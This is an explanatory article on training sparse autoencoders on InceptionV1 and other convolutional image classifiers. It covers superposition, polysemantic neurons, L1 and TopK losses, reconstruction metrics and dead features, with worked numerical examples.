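# Sparse autoencoders applied to InceptionV1 and other convolutional image networks

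## InceptionV1, its neurons and the idea of superposition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large dictionary learned during training. Researchers use SAEs to work out what the larger network represents. The method became well known through work on language models, but Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied it to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied it to deeper layers of the same classifier. InceptionV1 is one of the few networks whose neurons people have examined one by one, over thousands of hours, so an SAE's output can be compared with their findings.

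### The network

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, introduced the network as GoogLeNet, their team's name in that year's ImageNet competition. Most later work calls it InceptionV1. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the competition used 1,000 classes, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". The network takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and returns a probability for each class. It has 22 layers with parameters, but only about a twelfth as many parameters as the network that won the competition two years earlier.

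Nearly all of those layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. At each position, each filter computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath it, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces any negative result with zero. One filter's results over all positions form a channel. Interpretability researchers call a channel a neuron, even though it holds a map of numbers, because the same weights produce every number.

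The same output also contains an activation vector for each position on the image grid, made up of one value from every channel. The layer mixed3a, for instance, has 256 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, so one photograph yields 784 activation vectors of 256 numbers each. An SAE trains on these vectors.

The layers are named in order from the image to the classifier. The first three, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, are ordinary convolutions. The next nine are "Inception blocks", named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Between some layers, a max-pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small window, which halves the grid's height and width. Blocks with the same digit in their names have the same grid size.

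An Inception block is distinctive because it sends the same input through four parallel branches. The 1x1 branch only mixes channels at a single position. The 3x3 and 5x5 branches apply larger filters, each after a 1x1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. The pooling branch takes the maximum over a neighbourhood and then applies a 1x1 convolution. The block concatenates the four outputs into one long activation vector. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process an image at several scales at once, and reducing the channels kept the computation manageable. In mixed3b, for example, 256 incoming channels are reduced to 32 before the 5x5 filters are applied.

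| Layer | Grid | 1x1 | 3x3 | 5x5 | Pooling | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | – | – | – | – | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | – | – | – | – | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | – | – | – | – | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
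| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 384 | 384 | 128 | 128 | 1,024 |

These are the widths that Szegedy and colleagues published. The researchers who later wrote about the neurons in the online journal Distill studied a particular trained copy, and their counts match the published ones through mixed3b. They give 1,056 neurons for the first five layers, which is the sum of the first five rows. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) likewise counts 32 of 256 neurons in the 5x5 branch of mixed3a and 96 of 480 in that of mixed3b. From mixed4a on, the figures are those of the published design, and a trained copy may have different numbers of channels.

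Gorton compared a version of InceptionV1 written for the software library PyTorch with the original and found slight changes in its normalisation layers that significantly altered the network's behaviour. She corrected them so that her neurons would be the ones the Distill researchers had described. A neuron's number identifies it only within one set of trained weights.

### Studying neurons one at a time

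The Distill articles of 2020 and 2021 made up the Circuits project. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series with the deliberately strong claim that the neurons of a vision network, or failing that other directions in a layer, stand for things a person can understand, and that the weights connecting them do too. Many other researchers doubted this. Some argued that image networks rely mostly on texture and local structure, and that people often misread neurons that look meaningful.

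One example of what the project was looking for is a car detector, the neuron mixed4c/n/447 (the notation is layer/n/number). According to OpenAI, whose Microscope website shows a picture for every neuron of several vision networks, this neuron combines a wheel detector, mixed4b/n/373, with a window detector, mixed4b/n/237. A positive weight between two neurons means that the earlier one excites the later one. So if all three labels are right, the weights can be read as part of the network's program, in which wheels and windows count as evidence for a car. Olah and colleagues called such a group of neurons and weights a circuit.

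Everything here depends on the labels, and the labels rested mainly on two kinds of evidence.

Dataset examples are real images, or crops of them, on which a neuron fires. Researchers find them by running the network over ImageNet. Collecting only the strongest examples can mislead badly, since a neuron that fires most strongly on dog snouts may also respond moderately to many other things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the ability to cover the whole range of activation as an advantage of dataset examples. Gorton covers the range systematically by dividing it, from zero to the highest observed activation, into ten equal intervals and sampling images at random from each.

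Dataset examples can't separate what makes a neuron fire from what usually appears alongside it. If dogs in photographs tend to stand on grass, the images alone won't show which of the two the neuron detects. Feature visualisation addresses this by synthesising an image, starting from noise. It computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Grass will appear in the result only if it makes the neuron fire more. Olah and colleagues therefore treat the finished image as causal evidence, which seems right, though the evidence is about an extreme image unlike any photograph.

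Optimising a single image to activate a neuron may also show only one of its triggers, even if it has two unrelated ones. The usual remedy is to optimise several images at once and add a "diversity term" that rewards differences between them. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tried this on neurons that respond to curved lines. They got curves every time, even with the diversity term, and took that as strong evidence that these neurons have a single meaning.

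The project studied the curve detectors much more closely, using synthetic test images and hand-written weights that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour. Olah and colleagues still acknowledged that they could have missed a rare second trigger. Few other neurons were studied this closely. The researchers sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families such as edge, colour and boundary detectors, but said they had spent only a few minutes on many of the 1,056 neurons. Visualisations of neurons deeper in the network are harder to use. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, most of those in mixed5b are nonsensical collages.

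### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron mixed4e/n/55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this neuron produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate subjects with nothing evident in common. Olah and colleagues considered whether the neuron was responding to a shared property, such as a pair of round shiny things side by side, and rejected that explanation.

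A neuron with several unrelated meanings is called polysemantic, and one with a single meaning is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, which is a bigger problem than labeling the neurons, since one can simply list their meanings. Suppose a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings. The one set of weights between them has to serve 25 pairings of meanings. A strong positive weight might be there because wheels suggest cars, or because of any of the other 24 pairings, and nobody can consider the pairings separately.

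Neurons that fire on unrelated concepts are not unique to InceptionV1. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several earlier reports of them in vision models. It also cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and others that single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons, which is a more serious problem for the Circuits approach. Olah and colleagues disagreed, because they thought the typical neuron was understandable. They did not claim to know how common the exceptions were, and in 2020 the project's researchers were still asking whether these could be detected without a person inspecting them.

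Gorton describes these neurons as a roadblock for neuron-based circuit analysis. A few clean families in the early layers are enough for a few good articles, but an account of the whole network has to cover every neuron that matters, including those like mixed4e/n/55. Olah and colleagues hoped that someone might "unfold" the network, splitting each polysemantic neuron into pure features. SAEs attempt this, and a theory about why polysemantic neurons exist gives reason to expect them to work.

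### Superposition

The theory assumes that a layer represents features as directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a curve or a snout, and its direction is a particular pattern across the layer's neurons. (In this literature, "feature" can also mean an entry in an SAE's dictionary, which is at best an estimate of such a property.) When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If each direction coincided with its own neuron, every neuron would be monosemantic. But then a layer of 480 neurons could represent only 480 features, and photographs surely have more than 480 properties worth representing.

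Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer holds more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A plane is enough to show how this could work. Take two dimensions and three features, and give each feature a vector of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−½, √3/2)  d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

A later neuron can read a feature by taking the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If the feature directions were at right angles, their inner products would be 0 and the readings would not interfere with each other. A plane can contain at most two directions at right angles to each other. For the three directions above, the inner product of any pair is cos 120° = −0.5.

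If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first reading is correct. The other two should be zero, but feature 1 adds −0.5 to each, an effect known as interference. In this case a ReLU removes the interference completely, because it sets both negative readings to zero.

When two features are present, the ReLU only partly repairs the readings. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU removes the −1 but leaves features 1 and 2 at half their true strength. If all three features have strength 1, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as for an empty image, so no later neuron can recover any of the features.

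How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in 50% of inputs, and the layer would do better to keep only two features. If each is present in only 5% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.7%, and the layer can represent the third feature with little loss of accuracy. Features that are usually absent are called sparse, and their sparsity makes the overlap tolerable. Most visual properties are plausibly sparse. A dog's snout, for example, appears in few photographs, and in only a few patches of those.

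A real layer also has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane. Two random directions in the 480 dimensions of mixed3b typically have an inner product of about 0.05 in size, a tenth of the overlap in the example. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a mathematical result that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

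The plane also shows how a neuron could be polysemantic, responding to two unrelated features, while each feature still had a clean direction of its own. If a neuron's axis lay midway between d₁ and d₂, at 60 degrees to each, its activation would rise by 0.5 for each of the two features present. If feature 1 were a cat's face and feature 2 the front of a car, the neuron's dataset examples would look much like those of mixed4e/n/55. The plane is only an illustration, because the three directions above need negative values and InceptionV1's ReLU keeps activations from going negative.

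Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements by training small ReLU networks to store artificial features in fewer dimensions, at varying levels of sparsity. In one experiment, five features of unequal importance had to share two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Other runs produced triangles like the one above.

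They also offered an explanation for why so many of InceptionV1's neurons are monosemantic despite this. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neurons' axes apart from other directions, so training favors features that line up with them. The pressure to store more features works against this alignment. On this view, we should expect a layer to have some monosemantic and some polysemantic neurons.

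None of this evidence proves that InceptionV1 contains superposition. Superposition in real networks is still a hypothesis, though papers often state it as fact. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in toy models and warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Finding more SAE features than the layer has neurons is not proof alone either, because whoever builds the SAE chooses the size of its dictionary.

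Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Four equally common features, never present together, each call for a different prediction. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network is right about A and has to guess among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The paper is about language models, but this argument depends on the cross-entropy loss, which is also standard for image classifiers, so it probably applies to InceptionV1 too. If some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons arose this way, there may be no cleaner directions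 for an SAE to find.

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which came from vision science. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed that a code that describes each patch of a natural image with only a few active elements learns small oriented edge filters, much like those of cells in the primary visual cortex. The approach returned in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues and, independently, Cunningham and others trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of transformer language models.

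## Training a sparse autoencoder on a convolutional layer

InceptionV1's weights stay fixed while an SAE trains on its activations. A researcher runs photographs through the trained network, collects the activation vectors at some grid positions in one layer, and shuffles them into a training set. The SAE encodes each vector as a list of feature activations, then decodes the list into an approximation of the vector. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to lower the loss, which measures the error in the approximation. It doesn't use the photographs' class labels or a list of expected features.

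### Running the images

The normalisation error that Gorton corrected came from Lucent, the PyTorch feature visualisation library that supplied her copy of InceptionV1. It affected local response normalisation, which divides each channel's value by a quantity that grows with the activity of nearby channels at the same position. Every later layer receives the output of this step, so the error would have affected the SAEs' training data. Gorton submitted her correction to Lucent. Matthew Bozoukov also used Lucent for *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, but doesn't say whether his version included the fix.

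### Choosing positions on the grid

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a curve has the same direction in activation space wherever it appears in the image. One dictionary can therefore be used for all positions. Applying a trained SAE's encoder across the grid amounts to a 1x1 convolution with one output channel per feature, which gives each feature an activation map like a neuron's.

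Training on every position would be wasteful. Neighbouring vectors are strongly correlated because positions in mixed3b are only 8 pixels apart, while the patch of image that influences each one is many times wider. The 784 vectors from one photograph therefore contain much less information than 784 vectors from different photographs. Most positions also produce small activations, typically because they fall on background such as sky or walls, and an SAE trained on every position would use most of its computation on them.

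Gorton and Bozoukov both take ten vectors from each photograph, which is about 1.3% of the grid in mixed3b and about 5% of the smaller grids in the mixed4 layers. Gorton draws positions at random, with probability proportional to the size of the activation, while Bozoukov takes the ten largest vectors. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) describes the random draw more exactly. Size there means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared channel values, and the same position can't be picked twice. Because that paper compares each photograph with rotated and mirrored copies, it also leaves out positions beyond a certain distance from the centre to avoid problems that rotation causes at the edges.

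Suppose a dog covers 84 of the 784 positions in a photograph, with vectors of norm 10, and grass covers the other 700, with vectors of norm 1. A uniform draw would pick grass 89% of the time, and taking the ten largest vectors would never pick it. Drawing positions with probability proportional to their norm gives the dog a total weight of 840 and the grass 700, so the first pick is grass about 45% of the time.

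Proportional sampling makes features that fire on strong patches look more frequent in the training sample than they are in photographs, and it gives the SAE few examples from which to learn features for faint textures. Faint patches still appear, though, and a researcher can correct the frequencies afterwards by running the trained SAE over every position.

Keeping only the ten strongest positions loses more. A property that occurs only at weak positions never enters the training data, so the dictionary isn't trained to represent it. The ten strongest positions will often be neighbours on a single object, which makes the samples more correlated, and a second, weaker object in the photograph may be left out entirely. If the strongest positions in ImageNet photographs tend to fall on animals, the dictionary will have a larger share of animal features than the layer does. Bozoukov doesn't test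 for this.

Shuffling then mixes vectors from different photographs. Without it, a training step might use many nearly identical vectors from a few photographs, which would pull the SAE's weights towards whatever those photographs showed.

The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so taking ten vectors from each gives 12.8 million vectors per epoch (one pass through the data). Gorton reports training on 5 billion vectors, which is about 390 epochs, but she gives the number as "approximately 500 epochs", which would be 6.4 billion vectors. The discrepancy probably doesn't matter much, but either figure means that each photograph was used hundreds of times.

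Bozoukov's SAE trained on a billion vectors, or about 78 passes through the photographs. The ten largest vectors in a photograph are the same on every pass unless the photograph is cropped or altered, so the SAE may have trained on no more than 12.8 million distinct vectors. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion data points from a language model and found that more data made features subjectively sharper, but repeated vectors presumably help less than new ones.

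### Encoding, decoding and the loss

Gorton's SAEs partly follow a recipe from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of research notes on language models. For an activation vector x with n channels and a dictionary of m features, the encoder and decoder are:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The encoder matrix Wₑ has one row per feature. The encoder takes the inner product of that row with x, adds the feature's bias from bₑ, and applies the ReLU. The result, fᵢ(x), is the activation of feature i. The decoder matrix W_d has one column per feature, which is the feature's direction dᵢ. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector b_d. The loss for one vector is:

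L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features and is weighted by the L1 coefficient λ. Researchers want few features to be active, but the number of active features changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They penalize total activation instead because it changes smoothly.

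Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction at length 1. Anthropic's later version lets the lengths vary but penalizes the product of activation and length, so this rescaling doesn't lower the penalty. After training, a researcher can rescale every direction to length 1 and adjust the encoder to match, without changing any reconstruction. Anthropic considered the new penalty the most important of its changes to the recipe, and Gorton adopted it.

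### One pass by hand

The three directions from the discussion of superposition, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, can serve as a small dictionary:

d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−½, √3/2)  d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The rows of the encoder are these same directions, every encoder bias is −0.5, and b_d is zero. The input is x = (−1, 1.732) = 2d₂, meaning that feature 2 is present with strength 2 and the other two features are absent.

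| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product with x | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| After adding the bias | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Only the second feature fires, as it should, but at 1.5 instead of 2. The reconstruction, 1.5d₂ or (−0.75, 1.299), points in the right direction but is a quarter too short. The missing part has length 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.25 + 1.5λ.

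A bias of zero would have given a perfect reconstruction here, but training with an L1 penalty won't produce that bias. If feature 2 fires with activation a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa. Its slope with respect to a is −2(2 − a) + λ, which is zero when a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best activation is 1.5, which gives a loss of 1.75. The accurate activation of 2 has no squared error, but its penalty brings the loss to 2.

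This effect is called shrinkage. When a feature is present alone, its activation is λ/2 below its true strength, however strong it is, and a feature weaker than λ/2 doesn't activate at all. The bias also makes interference worse. When features 1 and 2 occur together at strength 1, interference halves their activations and the bias reduces them to zero, so the SAE gives the same output as for an empty patch.

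Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on language models. They fixed the dictionary and the set of active features, then searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these activations were on average larger than the encoder's. No one has published this test for InceptionV1, but the derivation above doesn't depend on the kind of network. Researchers comparing activation strengths between SAEs with different L1 coefficients have to allow for shrinkage.

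The effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation vector becomes ten times longer, the squared error grows a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold, so λ must also grow tenfold to have the same effect. Anthropic therefore rescales the data so that the average length of a vector is √n, and suggests λ = 5 as a default. Gorton's coefficients lie between 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. In the loss as written above, coefficients that small would shrink activations by a few millionths at most and would hardly encourage sparsity unless the activations were also tiny. She presumably scaled her activations or her loss in a way she doesn't describe. Anyone trying to repeat the work would therefore have to find suitable coefficients again, and the fiftyfold difference between her coefficients for the first two layers doesn't show that the penalty encouraged sparsity fifty times more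 strongly in one of them.

### The TopK alternative

A TopK SAE sets the number of active features directly. Bozoukov gives the equations as:

z = TopK(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². In the worked example, with k = 1 and no encoder bias, the SAE would keep the 2 and rebuild x perfectly. Gao and colleagues repeated their search for better activations on TopK SAEs and found that the better activations did not generally tend to be larger. TopK SAEs also reconstructed language-model activations more accurately than L1 SAEs with the same number of active features. In a replication published in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers also found that TopK had a clear advantage over the L1 penalty.

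The drawback is that k is the same for every vector. Gao and colleagues call this probably suboptimal for text, and it seems at least as bad for photographs, since a patch of empty sky has to use as many features as a dog's face. Some of the features active on the sky may be there only to bring the total to k. Two newer variants avoid this, though Gorton and Bozoukov used neither. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of vectors, so a complicated patch can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to a widely used SAE library, describes JumpReLU as state of the art.

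Bozoukov also made the encoder the transpose of the decoder to reduce the number of dead features. The SAE must then detect each feature along the same direction it uses to reconstruct it, which causes errors when directions overlap. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (½, √3/2) are 60 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the tied encoder gives activations of 1 and 0.5. An encoder with separate weights could use the row (0, 2/√3) for the second feature. This row is perpendicular to the first direction, so it gives 0 when only the first feature is present, and it still gives 1 for the second. Gao and colleagues made the encoder and decoder match only at the start of training, so the encoder could learn such corrections.

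### The settings used

The inputs to the SAE vary more in newer work on convolutional networks. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, to classify aircraft, then trained an SAE on grid positions in its final stage.

| Study | Layer | Channels | Sparsity | Expansion factor | Features | Training vectors |
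|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | conv2d0 | 64 | λ = 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 128 | 10 an image, 5 billion in all |
| Gorton | conv2d1 | 64 | λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 256 | same |
| Gorton | conv2d2 | 192 | λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 768 | same |
| Gorton | mixed3a, 3x3 branch | 128 | λ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 1,024 | same |
| Gorton | mixed3b, 5x5 branch | 96 | λ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 768 | same |
| Bozoukov | mixed4a to mixed4e | 512 to 832 | k = 32 | 16 | 8,192 to 13,312 | 10 an image, about 1 billion per SAE |
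| Sharma | ConvNeXt, final stage | 768 | L1 penalty | 10.7 | 8,192 | 100 passes |

For InceptionV1, the number of features is the expansion factor times the published number of channels. Gorton trained on one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b, so her mixed3b dictionary has 8 times as many features as the branch has channels, but 1.6 times as many as the whole layer has. Bozoukov's SAEs cover whole layers. A dictionary from one study can therefore be more than ten times larger than one from the other, and differences between their features may come from dictionary size, sampling or SAE type as well as layer depth.

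Gorton also trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, on mixed3b. It reconstructs the layer's activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of a photograph from the activations for the original alone. Gorton trained it with λ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ in a single pass over the photographs, again using ten positions from each.

Some studies avoid choosing positions. *SALVE* (2025) trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on ResNet-18, another convolutional classifier, using the 512 numbers produced by averaging each channel over the whole grid. Each photograph supplies one vector, and training ran for 1,000 passes. Averaging removes most of the correlation problem but also discards location, so a feature's activation can indicate that a photograph contains a wheel, but not where the wheel is.

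### How well does the reconstruction match?

Reconstruction error is the most direct measure of an SAE, but the raw squared error is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the activations. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), SAEs trained on ImageNet patches had a mean squared error of 114.62 for the image transformer DINOv3 and 0.35 for another, SigLIP 2. Most of that difference probably reflects the scale of the two transformers' activations. Gao and colleagues normalise the error by dividing it by the error from always predicting the average vector, so a perfect reconstruction scores 0 and predicting the average scores 1. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 minus the normalised error.

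A low error means little without L0, the number of features active on one activation vector, because an SAE can reconstruct almost anything if enough features fire. Anthropic's results for a one-layer language model show the trade-off:

| λ | L0 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 13.1% |

L0 can also be unstable. Anthropic describes cases where training for twice as long with half as many features changed the error by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. On a convolutional layer, L0 is measured per position. With k = 32, a photograph can have up to 6,272 active entries across the 196 positions of mixed4a, still far fewer than the layer's roughly 100,000 neuron values.

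Good scores on both measures don't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible vector. It would have an L0 of 1 and no error, but its entries would reveal nothing about how the layer is organised. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory.

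The squared error also weights every direction equally, although the classifier may depend heavily on directions that account for little of the variance. Sharma's SAE explained 99.78% of the variance on test photographs, but the task was to tell similar aircraft apart, and the details that distinguish them could lie in the remaining 0.22%.

A more demanding test is to replace the layer's activation vector at every position with its reconstruction x̂, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much the network's accuracy at classifying photographs drops. If an SAE covers only one branch, as Gorton's do in mixed3a and mixed3b, the researcher replaces that branch's channels and leaves the others unchanged. This test would be especially informative for an SAE trained on the ten largest vectors, because the SAE would also have to reconstruct the 186 weaker positions of a mixed4 layer, which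 its training left out.

Some papers convert the drop into a percentage of performance recovered, using the network with the layer set to zero as the baseline. This can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of photographs, on 63% with the reconstruction and on 0.1% with the layer set to zero, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. By this measure the reconstruction recovers 90% of the accuracy, even though the number of correct answers has fallen by a tenth. Gao and colleagues found a more extreme example in the language model GPT-4. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2%, but with the reconstruction GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation.

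Accuracy also depends on which vectors the researcher replaces with reconstructions. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested sparse reconstructions in CLIP image transformers, which have a separate vector for each patch and one "class token" that summarises the image. Replacing only the class token left accuracy nearly unchanged or slightly improved it. When the researchers replaced the patch vectors, which are the closer equivalent of InceptionV1's grid positions, accuracy depended on how many layers they replaced.

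The published papers on InceptionV1 leave most of these measures out. Gorton reports no reconstruction error, L0 or accuracy loss in either her paper on the early layers or the one on crosscoders. Bozoukov reports neither reconstruction error nor accuracy loss, though the choice of k fixes L0 at 32. Such measures can be reported for convolutional networks. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) plotted reconstruction error and classification accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images against sparsity, and found very consistent trends for ResNet across types of SAE and expansion factors.

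The only detailed figures for comparison come from transformers, so they are a loose guide at best. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), SAEs with about 20 active features explained roughly 75% of the variance in layer 11 of a CLIP transformer. Enlarging the dictionary from 1 to 64 times the number of channels made almost no difference in layer 11, but raised the variance explained in layer 22 from 69% to 77%. If InceptionV1's SAEs did about as well, they would leave about a quarter of a layer's variance unexplained.

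The missing figures limit claims about a whole layer. In the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, for example, Gorton's SAE describes 96 channels with 768 features, but her paper doesn't show whether 5 or 50 of those features are typically active at a position. Researchers can still check an individual feature, such as a curve detector, against photographs and synthetic curves, even if the SAE reconstructs everything else badly.

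## Features that never fire

Many SAEs contain dead features, which are dictionary entries that never activate. The dictionary sizes published for InceptionV1 include any dead features, so they are upper limits on the number of working features. Nobody seems to have published a dead-feature rate for InceptionV1, but SAEs trained on language models have had rates of 7% and 90%. At 7%, a mixed4a SAE with 8,192 dictionary entries would have 7,619 working features, or about 15 for each of the layer's 512 channels. At 90%, it would have 819, or 1.6 per channel.

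### How a feature dies

Training changes a weight only if a small change in it would alter the loss. For feature i, let wᵢ be its row of the encoder and pᵢ the encoder's result before the ReLU. With the L1 loss given earlier, the gradient for the row is:

∂L/∂wᵢ = (λ‖dᵢ‖ − 2dᵢ·(x − x̂)) x  if pᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The λ term comes from the penalty and pushes the activation down. The other term pushes it up if the feature's direction points towards the remaining error. A feature that fires without removing much error is therefore pushed down each time it fires, and pᵢ may eventually be negative for every vector in the training data. From then on, the encoder row and the bias get no gradient, because their gradients are zero when pᵢ is negative. The direction dᵢ gets none either, because its gradient is proportional to the feature's activation, which is now always zero.

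The earlier three-direction dictionary shows why the feature can't recover. Suppose feature 3's bias has fallen to −3 and the input is 2d₃. The inner product is 2, so p₃ is −1 and the feature doesn't fire. The other two features don't fire either, because their inner products with the input are negative. The reconstruction is therefore zero, and the squared error is 4. Feature 3 could remove all of that error, but raising its bias slightly, to −2.9, leaves p₃ negative and the loss unchanged. The gradient with respect to the bias is therefore zero on this input, even though a larger increase would reduce the loss.

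In a TopK SAE, a feature can die even when its pᵢ is positive, if k other features always have larger values. Its weights then get no gradient either, but it may start firing again if the other features' values fall.

### Dead or merely rare

No one can check a feature on every possible image, so "dead" always means silent over some stretch of data. Take a feature that fires on one vector in a million. SAEs train on batches, and with 4,096 vectors in each, this feature appears about once in 244 batches. If its firings are independent of one another, the chance of wrongly declaring it dead depends on the window as follows:

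| Window | Vectors | Expected firings | Chance of no firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 batches | 409,600 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 1 million vectors | 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 batches | 4,096,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 10 million vectors | 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

Researchers use windows across this whole range. Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes, each supplying one activation vector). *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 training steps for one language model and 1,000 for another. The number of vectors each step covers depends on the batch size. In batches of 4,096, 1,000 steps cover 4 million vectors, but in the batches of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues mostly use, they cover 131 million.

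If ten vectors are sampled from each ImageNet photograph, a feature that fires on just one vector in every photograph of a single class would fire on one vector in 10,000. It would fire about 41 times even in the 100-batch window. A feature that fires on one vector in a million would fire about 13 times in a pass through ImageNet, which is about 1% of the number of photographs in one class. With a short window, a feature for a whole dog breed is therefore unlikely to be wrongly counted as dead, but a feature for an unusual harness easily could be.

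A feature that rarely fires doesn't necessarily represent a specific concept. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* found a cluster of features in a language-model SAE that fired extremely rarely, but no truly dead ones. The rare features were "all the same feature". A histogram of firing frequencies would show such a cluster even when the count of dead features is zero.

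### Keeping features alive

The oldest common remedy is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used on their language model. At a few set points in training, they listed the features that had not fired for thousands of steps. They then measured the SAE's loss on a large sample of inputs and drew one for each dead feature, favouring those with high loss. They scaled that input to length 1 and used it as the feature's new direction. They used a shorter copy as its encoder row, reset its bias to zero, and cleared the optimiser's running averages for the changed weights.

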